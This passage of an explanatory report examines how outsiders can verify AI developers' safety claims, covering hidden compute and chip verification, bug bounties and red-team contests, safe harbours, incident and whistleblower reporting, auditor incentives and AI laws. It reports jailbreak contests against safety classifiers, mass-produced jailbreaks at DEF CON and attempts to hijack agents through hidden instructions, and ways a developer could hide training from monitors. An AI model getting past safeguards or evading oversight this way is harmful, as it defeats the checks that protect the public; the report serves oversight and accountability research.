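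| Physical sensors | Power and similar measurements are compared with declared work | Converting a signal into an amount of work is still difficult |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | The result depends on how many people know, and on their loyalties |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by their own means | Other countries may be unable to check it |

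Using several layers of verification protects against the failure of any one. The layers that rely on people need the least new technology, so a treaty could begin with them while engineers work on the rest.

The eight schemes in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison overlap a great deal. One, from a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, combines inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices on and around chips with cryptographic proofs of training, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another of the eight, is a draft treaty that would move most AI chips, and every cluster above a small size, into monitored facilities. Four of the schemes limit training compute. Two of these would prohibit a run as large as Heron 2's, and the other two would require a licence. Koopmanschap and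 Barten found that the eight schemes, as a group, focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

### Chips that nobody declared

Finding hidden chips may be the hardest part of verifying a treaty. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, but that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI didn't look for smaller sites.

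Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-type chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if its owner were actively hiding it.

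By the same calculation, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to repeat Heron 2's training, and 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed to a tenth, 1,000 chips could do it in 290 days, in a building that looks ordinary from above. Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections, so a developer that wanted to cheat could spread the work across several small sites.

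Improvements in efficiency therefore weaken any fixed limit on compute. A government can lower the limit, but then it has more owners to monitor and smaller sites to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

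### Why a verified total does not make a model safe

Compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities and a worse guide to what it will do. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two may differ only in code and data. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish checking that a developer obeyed a technical rule, such as a limit on computing operations, from showing that the rule prevents the harm people are worried about.

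Arms control inspectors had an easier task in this respect. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to explain that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. It argues that there is no equivalent for detecting whether an AI system will cause harm, and that interpretability can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

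Heron 2's auditors could account for every chip-hour and confirm that the company had trained only one model of that size, but they would still have to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

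## Bounties, incident reports and whistleblowers

Heron 2's auditors work for weeks or months, with whatever access the company has granted. Once the model is on sale, other people learn things about it that the auditors never will. Customers find faults that nobody tested for, and staff know which results the company left off the card and which models it has kept private. The company didn't choose these people to check its claims, and they can contradict its card if they have a reason to speak and a safe way to do it.

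### Paying strangers to find faults

Software companies have long run "bug bounties", which pay outsiders to report security faults to the company instead of publishing or selling them. Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers do the same for bias and safety. They saw bounties as a supplement to model documentation, since outsiders could report faults that the developer had missed and so had not listed. A report could deserve payment even if the developer had no fix, because customers benefit from an accurate warning.

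The company running a bounty decides which faults count, how much to pay for them, who judges the reports and when to publish them. Any of these choices can weaken the check. If the developer judges the reports, it decides whether its own claim was wrong, and it may keep every submission private even if it advertises the bounty publicly. Brundage and colleagues warned that such programmes give little assurance without explicit rules for handling reports. They also thought there might be too few bounty hunters to support strong conclusions.

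Twitter tried the idea a year later on the program that chose how to crop users' photographs. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), anyone could enter during one week in the summer. Entrants received the model and its code, which gave them far more than black-box access. IAPP's *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge* lists five prizes, with $3,500 for first place, and Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) puts the total at $7,000. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that were slim, young and light- or warm-skinned. The next two found bias against people with white or grey hair and against Arabic script. Twitter presented these results publicly, and Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised it for doing so.

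### Two contests at DEF CON

DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a much larger exercise in 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names eight developers whose models took part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They reported 6,384 failures, of which the judges accepted 2,702, according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

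ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that 76% of attempts to produce faulty mathematics succeeded, compared with 45% for legal misinformation. Those rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to cause failures and chose which conversations to submit. The official report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, had authors from Cohere and Google, two of the companies tested. They state that they did the analysis independently.

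The 2024 contest was smaller but more useful for checking documents, because entrants had to contradict a model card. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, against a card with deliberately lofty claims. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The system logged every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide failed attempts.

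Most early entries consisted of one harmful answer, which does not contradict a claim about a rate, such as that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. An entrant who asked 200 such questions and got 20 harmful answers would have good evidence against this claim, because a model that met it would give that many less than 1% of the time. The judges added $50 rewards for interesting single failures, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Entrants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying the smaller reward for jailbreaks.

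The prize for the best single submission went to someone who showed that OLMo would give legal advice and invent legal documents. As the winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the organisers then added a warning about professional advice to the card. While processing reports, the judges, who worked for the organisations responsible for OLMo's safety, discovered that they had connected the model to its safety filter more permissively than they intended. They hadn't known exactly which configuration people were testing.

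### What an unclaimed prize shows

The best-documented bounty that nobody won tested Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic published the results in early 2025. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an offer of up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

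Suppose a universal jailbreak takes *H* hours of work to find on average, and that each hour is as likely to succeed as any other. The chance that nobody finds one in 4,720 hours is then

e^(−4720/H),

which stays above 5% as long as *H* is more than about 1,600. The unclaimed prize is therefore compatible with a system that would fail roughly once per 1,600 hours of effort. If the lower estimate of hours is right, it is compatible with one failure per 1,100.

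In February 2025, a week-long public demonstration tested an updated version, which refused fewer harmless questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four entries then succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told entrants when they were making progress, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and that the company left the defences unchanged all week. Even so, the first bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak didn't prove that the next version had none, and entrants found one within days.

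Hours also differ in quality, and skilled people choose work that pays well. At 1,600 hours per success, a $15,000 prize pays less than $10 an hour. Someone who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere would be worse off after 150 hours, even if certain to win. An unclaimed prize may show only that the best people didn't think it was worth trying, but a group that wanted a weapon might value success far more than the prize money.

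In 2026 a single company could offer very different sums for related skills. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rewards for ordinary security faults. In July, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology (OpenAI, 2026). The other figures come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum.

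| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Faults in its software | $172,000, with bonuses | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted or invited applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
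| Google, AI products | Security and abuse faults, excluding jailbreaks | $20,000 | The public |

Heron 2's claim about biological weapons would fall under the second or third kind of programme. There are good reasons to keep such findings confidential, but a non-disclosure agreement means the public must rely on the developer to report what the testers found.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models' safeguards, offered $300,000 in prizes in October, in its largest contest yet. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Entrants tried to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in what the agents read. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, and its best performer in the early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. But its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson,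 said that fewer people were now able and willing to test leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. With fewer capable testers, an unclaimed prize of the same size is weaker evidence that a model's safeguards work.

### Scope and judging

OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty to the public in March. It covers agents that take harmful actions but excludes jailbreaks, and it accepts a hijacking method only if it works at least half the time. A method that works one time in ten would not qualify, though it could affect many people if millions used the agent. DIGIT counted two rewarded reports in the first few days, with an average reward of $500, while the company's older security bounty had 417 rewarded reports. The Effective Altruism Forum critique later counted six for the safety bounty, with a recent average of $250, the minimum payment.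 Its author thinks OpenAI's systems are probably fairly robust, but outsiders can't tell because the company doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects.

Bounty rules differ so much between companies that readers can learn little from the fact that a company has a bounty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks, Google excluded jailbreaks, and DeepSeek had no bounty.

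Judging reports has also become harder. McGregor and colleagues compare each of their 200 reports to a small peer review, and AI can now write plausible reports much faster than people can check them. GitHub split its bug bounty programme into a public and a private one in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). By October, Google, facing the same problem, had frozen its bounty for open-source software (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Both are security programmes, but safety bounties seem at least as vulnerable, because a transcript of a chatbot misbehaving is easy to produce and hard to assess. Private programmes reduce the workload by letting the company choose who takes part, but this gives up some of the independence that made bounties attractive.

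### Protection for people who test without permission

Outside a bounty, testing whether Heron 2 refuses to help with a weapon probably breaks the terms of service, and the company can close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers during work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. These cases come from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with their research, so they leave out anyone who was frightened off.

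The paper asks companies for two promises:

- *A legal safe harbour.* The company won't sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report faults promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone.
- *A technical safe harbour.* The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and offers an appeal when it suspends one. It could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, and they would answer for any misuse.

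The legal protection depends on what the researcher did, so criminals couldn't obtain it by calling themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not be the only judge of good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed the company to be the only judge. A company can't waive criminal law, and generating some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose.

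None of the seven developers in the study offered researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the study, although the study still found the scope ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne 2026). The US Justice Department had already said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new document was meant to extend such protections to AI. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it, so a tester should check the developer's own policy before starting.

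### Where a report goes

A researcher who finds a fault may not know whom to tell, especially if it affects several companies' models. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports and a shared system for passing them on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned this proposal into a working form after consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations. It also compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked for the name of the model but not its version or how the person had accessed it, so even an honest developer might struggle to reproduce the fault. The comparison found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

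FLARE-AI is a reporting form with six required questions that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. If a copy goes to a public database, the report stays public even if the developer ignores it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they describe it as a tool for coordination, not for meeting legal duties.

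### Incident reports

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. A developer that publishes its failures when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage, so Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral organisation could collect reports confidentially and remove the companies' names.

Public incident databases have mostly recorded harms that were already known. Volunteers and contractors built the pilot of the AI Incident Database by collecting published accounts of harm. Two entries in the database concern lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had invented. Nobody had attacked the model, so a search for jailbreaks would have missed the problem.

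A database like this can refute a developer's claim that its model has never caused a certain kind of harm, but it doesn't show how many incidents are missing. Statisticians sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two lists. Suppose one database has 200 chatbot incidents, another has 150, and 50 appear in both. The first contains a third of the second's entries, so if the two found their cases independently, the first presumably contains a third of all incidents, and the total is about 600. But both lists depend on the press and tend to include the same famous cases, so the estimate is probably too low. It also misses incidents recorded only in the developer's logs, since those can't appear in either list.

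Mandatory reporting should reach some of those, but it has so far produced little public evidence about general-purpose models. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027 and will combine the reports and leave out names.

Incident reporting has a longer record in the car industry. In June 2022, the US road-safety regulator published the first reports it had required from makers of automated-driving technology. They covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving more fully automated vehicles. The regulator warned against comparing manufacturers, partly because some cars send crash data to their maker automatically and others don't. A company that monitors its products more closely will have more incidents to report.

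Reports required by law can also be incomplete. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the regulator omitted the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. Investigators could prove the omission because the car's cameras had recorded what happened. An AI developer's logs could also be used to prove omissions, if the developer keeps them and someone else can demand them.

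### Whistleblowers

Customers can't encounter a model that the company never sells, and bounty hunters can't find a test result that the company left off the card. Unless an auditor has very deep access, an employee may be the only person who can contradict the card on sub-claim (e), that Heron 2's developer uses no other model of similar ability.

The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* employees has an independent chance *r* of reporting a hidden model, the chance that at least one does is

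1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each person on a project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64% for a project with 50 people and 10% for one with five. Training a rival to Heron 2 from scratch would involve many staff, but a handful of people could remove its refusals by fine-tuning. Colleagues also share loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true chances could be much lower.

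Contracts and the risk of losing money discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's 2025 law on frontier AI now protects some staff who report catastrophic risks. The Effective Altruism Forum critique also mentions paying people who expose serious risks inside a company, which could offset some of what they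 stand to lose.

One of the letter's signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the *New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India using an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said he had heard that Microsoft did so without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position and confirmed that some tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

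Microsoft's first answer may have been an honest mistake, but readers with no other source would have believed it. Kokotajlo's knowledge was partly second-hand, but he turned out to be right. Even so, the public learned of the tests only after more than a year, when GPT-4 had long been on sale.

Other disputes never reach such a clear end. Peiter Zatko, who was Twitter's head of security when he helped judge its bias bounty, accused the company in 2022 of misleading regulators about its security. Twitter called this a false narrative. Insiders can be mistaken, bear a grudge or know only part of the story. An allegation is most useful when it is specific enough for someone else to check. If an employee tells Heron 2's auditor that a research team has been running an undeclared model since March, the auditor can ask for that team's job logs and the saved weights.

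## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what the law requires

Suppose Heron 2's auditor gets those logs and finds the undeclared model. The developer chose and pays this auditor, and will decide next year whether to rehire it. The auditor therefore has a reason to call the model a minor omission or to accept the developer's first explanation.

This pressure exists even when nobody is corrupt. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years unless it writes a damaging report. Leniency is worth $1.5 million to the firm. If there is a 5% chance that someone later exposes the lenient report, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the firm more than $30 million. A small audit firm doesn't have that much to lose. Most auditors presumably care about more than profit, but the incentive to be lenient would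 be weaker if their future income didn't depend on their findings or if exposure were more likely.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested both remedies. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that this system was "largely corrupted", with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

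The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed the auditors' working conditions:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- A second team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and the auditors knew that this would happen.
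- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the second team's.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely than those under the old rules to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, even though the legal limits were the same for both groups. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate readings.

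Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But they randomly assigned plants to the new system, so the results are still unusually good evidence that how auditors are hired affects what they report.

The package is harder to copy for AI audits than for pollution audits. A second team can put a probe into the same chimney and expect roughly the same number, but two competent teams could spend ten weeks on Heron 2 and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. Re-checks would work best on the narrow parts of an audit, such as the marking of the 600 answers or the hash of the weights. Where an audit needs judgement, an overseer could measure the auditor's skill by planting faults in test models, as with the interpretability tools. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to assign to auditors, whereas only a few companies build the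 most capable AI models.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The remedies under discussion for AI audits come mostly from accounting and from experiments like the one in Gujarat.

With *pooled payment*, every large developer pays into a common fund, and a body that the developers don't control picks and pays each auditor. In the example above, leniency would no longer earn the audit firm $1.5 million, so even a small risk of exposure would deter it. But developers can reward an auditor in other ways, such as consulting contracts, early access to models or jobs. A pool would work only if auditors had to refuse or disclose these rewards. The small number of qualified audit firms is also a problem. If three firms were qualified to examine Heron 2's developer, a random draw would pick the previous year's firm a third of the time, and all three could expect to audit the developer again before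 long.

An auditor on a fixed fee earns the same amount however little work it does. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat partly addressed this weakness.

*Cooling-off periods* limit how soon people can move between an auditor and the company it audits. In the US, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of a job offer, and would stop former employees from auditing their own work. It would also shrink a workforce that is already too small, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer. A rule that covers only lead auditors and senior company staff might be a reasonable compromise.

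Under *accreditation*, auditors need a licence to sell audits, which an authority grants for demonstrated skill and can revoke for misconduct. This gives even a small firm a much stronger reason to refuse to write a dishonest report, because it could lose its whole business rather than one client. But it is hard to decide what to examine candidates on while auditors still lack an agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

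The most ambitious proposal is a body that oversees the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or ban firms that fall short. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees that cover the board's costs.

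Congress did not adopt pooled payment. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, although the 2002 law gave that decision to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers whose accounts are being audited. The oversight board mainly makes poor audits more likely to be discovered. In about 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of its opinion. The inspectors pick some of the audits they review because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. It is still a sobering result for a profession with a century of practice, detailed standards and an overseer, all of which AI auditors lack.

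### When a weak audit may be worse than none

Critics of the present arrangements worry that a weak audit makes a developer's claims more believable than they deserve to be. Suppose half of all developers have sound safety practices, and a rigorous audit passes 95% of the sound developers and 10% of the unsound ones. A developer that passes then has about a 90% chance of being sound. If a weak audit passes 95% of the sound developers but 80% of the unsound ones, passing it raises that chance from 50% to only 54%. The harm comes when readers can't tell the two kinds of audit apart and are 90% confident in a developer that passed the weak one.

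Defenders of early audits reply that the public already relies on system cards, which nobody outside the company has to check. They say that even a light audit catches honest mistakes, as METR's first review of Anthropic did. They also argue that auditors get better only by doing audits, so waiting for a mature standard might mean waiting forever. The AI Assurance Levels are meant to state how much confidence an audit supports, and publishing that statement would help readers tell a weak audit from a rigorous one.

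These replies are convincing when the auditor publishes what it saw and what it took on trust, as METR did, but less so when the public learns only that an audit took place. Gujarat's experience also suggests that weak audits don't improve by themselves. The state's compulsory audits were close to worthless, and the falsehoods came to light because someone took a second set of measurements. That is a reason to include re-checks in an AI audit scheme from the start.

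### What each regime requires

A government can make developers publish a document, punish them if the document is false, or make them let an outsider check it. California and New York require publication and penalize false statements. Illinois also requires an audit, and the European Union (EU) combines reports to a regulator with outside testing.

| Regime | Who is covered | Document | False statements | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
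|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework, and a public report on each new model | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | The attorney general can sue over them | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
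| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Close to California's | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Follows California's template | Annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | General-purpose models presumed to carry systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Framework and model reports, mainly for the regulator | Fines for misleading the regulator | External evaluators, with exceptions, for companies that sign the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
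| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies that signed | None among its four commitments | No rule | An external auditor, hired by the company | None |

### California: a true document

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the claim about Heron 2 would fall under the law.

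The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require developers to use third parties. When a large developer releases a new model, it also has to produce a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

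A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about whether it follows its own framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it means the law mainly addresses candour. If Heron 2's developer sincerely believed, on decent grounds, that its 600 questions were a good test, it would have broken no rule even if the model could help a terrorist. A developer that avoided looking for bad news would find it harder to show that its statement was reasonable.

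The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that lawmakers added this exception while revising the bill and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. In the earlier example, a fine of that size failed to deter a lie worth $50 million, even when detection was certain.

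Several less prominent provisions bear directly on Heron 2's sub-claims:

- The count of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heron 2's card gives its training as "about 10²⁶". If that figure leaves out the later stages, the true total may be above the threshold, so the developer has a legal reason to understate it. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it recommends changes to these definitions.
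- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The normal interval is three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. This is the nearest the law comes to sub-claim (e), that no other model of similar ability is in use. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so an official might hold a document that contradicts the card while the public has only the card.
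- A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That makes the undisclosed revisions Zhu found riskier for a company, although the law doesn't require a marked-up copy.
- A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

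The law's special whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to learn of a hidden model might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a legal violation.

### New York and Illinois: adding an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows the same template as California's law, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines repeat offenders more. It doesn't require an outside audit either.

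Illinois requires audits of AI developers, a duty that no other state had imposed when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Much of its text comes from California law. For instance, the list of subjects for a safety framework in Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* includes the same items on securing unreleased weights and on risks from internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying only on what developers write about themselves.

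An Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of becoming a large frontier developer. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor evaluates whether the company substantially complies with the act and assesses its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted report, and to send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for keeping the results.

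A compliance audit of Heron 2's developer would check whether the company ran the tests that its framework promised, which is close to sub-claim (b) and narrower than most readers will assume. If the framework promised 600 easy questions, the company could pass the audit with a test that revealed nothing about what the model can do. A good auditor might criticise the test while assessing internal controls, and readers could see some of that criticism in a redacted report, but the company still writes the plan that the auditor measures it against.

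The independence rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes rules that prohibit the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibit the auditor's pay from depending on the audit's results. The audit firm with $300,000 of annual profit would satisfy both rules because it owns no shares in its client and charges a fixed fee, but it would still have an incentive to please the client in order to keep the contract for another five years. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as audited companies did in Gujarat before the experiment.

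Illinois requires an auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have expertise in frontier model safety. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that no body licenses, registers or disciplines AI auditors. The column appeared in a trade magazine for accountants, who would gain work if lawmakers decided that audits of AI companies needed a licensed profession. But the gap is real, and Illinois has until 2028 to fill it.

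The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

### The European Union: evaluators and a regulator that can test

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the number used to train Heron 2. Providers of such models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

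Under the safety chapter, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and have qualified external evaluators test it, in addition to their own staff. A company can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, found none and told the AI Office. The second exemption is understandable given how few qualified evaluators there are, but it means that a shortage of them excuses companies from external evaluation.

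The Code is more specific about access after release. Signatories give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

Companies still choose these evaluators. But the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when the company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. This resembles the Gujarat reform more closely than anything in the American laws does, because the authority that receives the findings also picks the investigator.

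Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks these rules, refuses access, or supplies incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million. The largest fine in Illinois for a repeat violation would be $3 million.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on a promise, a two-page accord that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safety control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also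 assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives all their reports.

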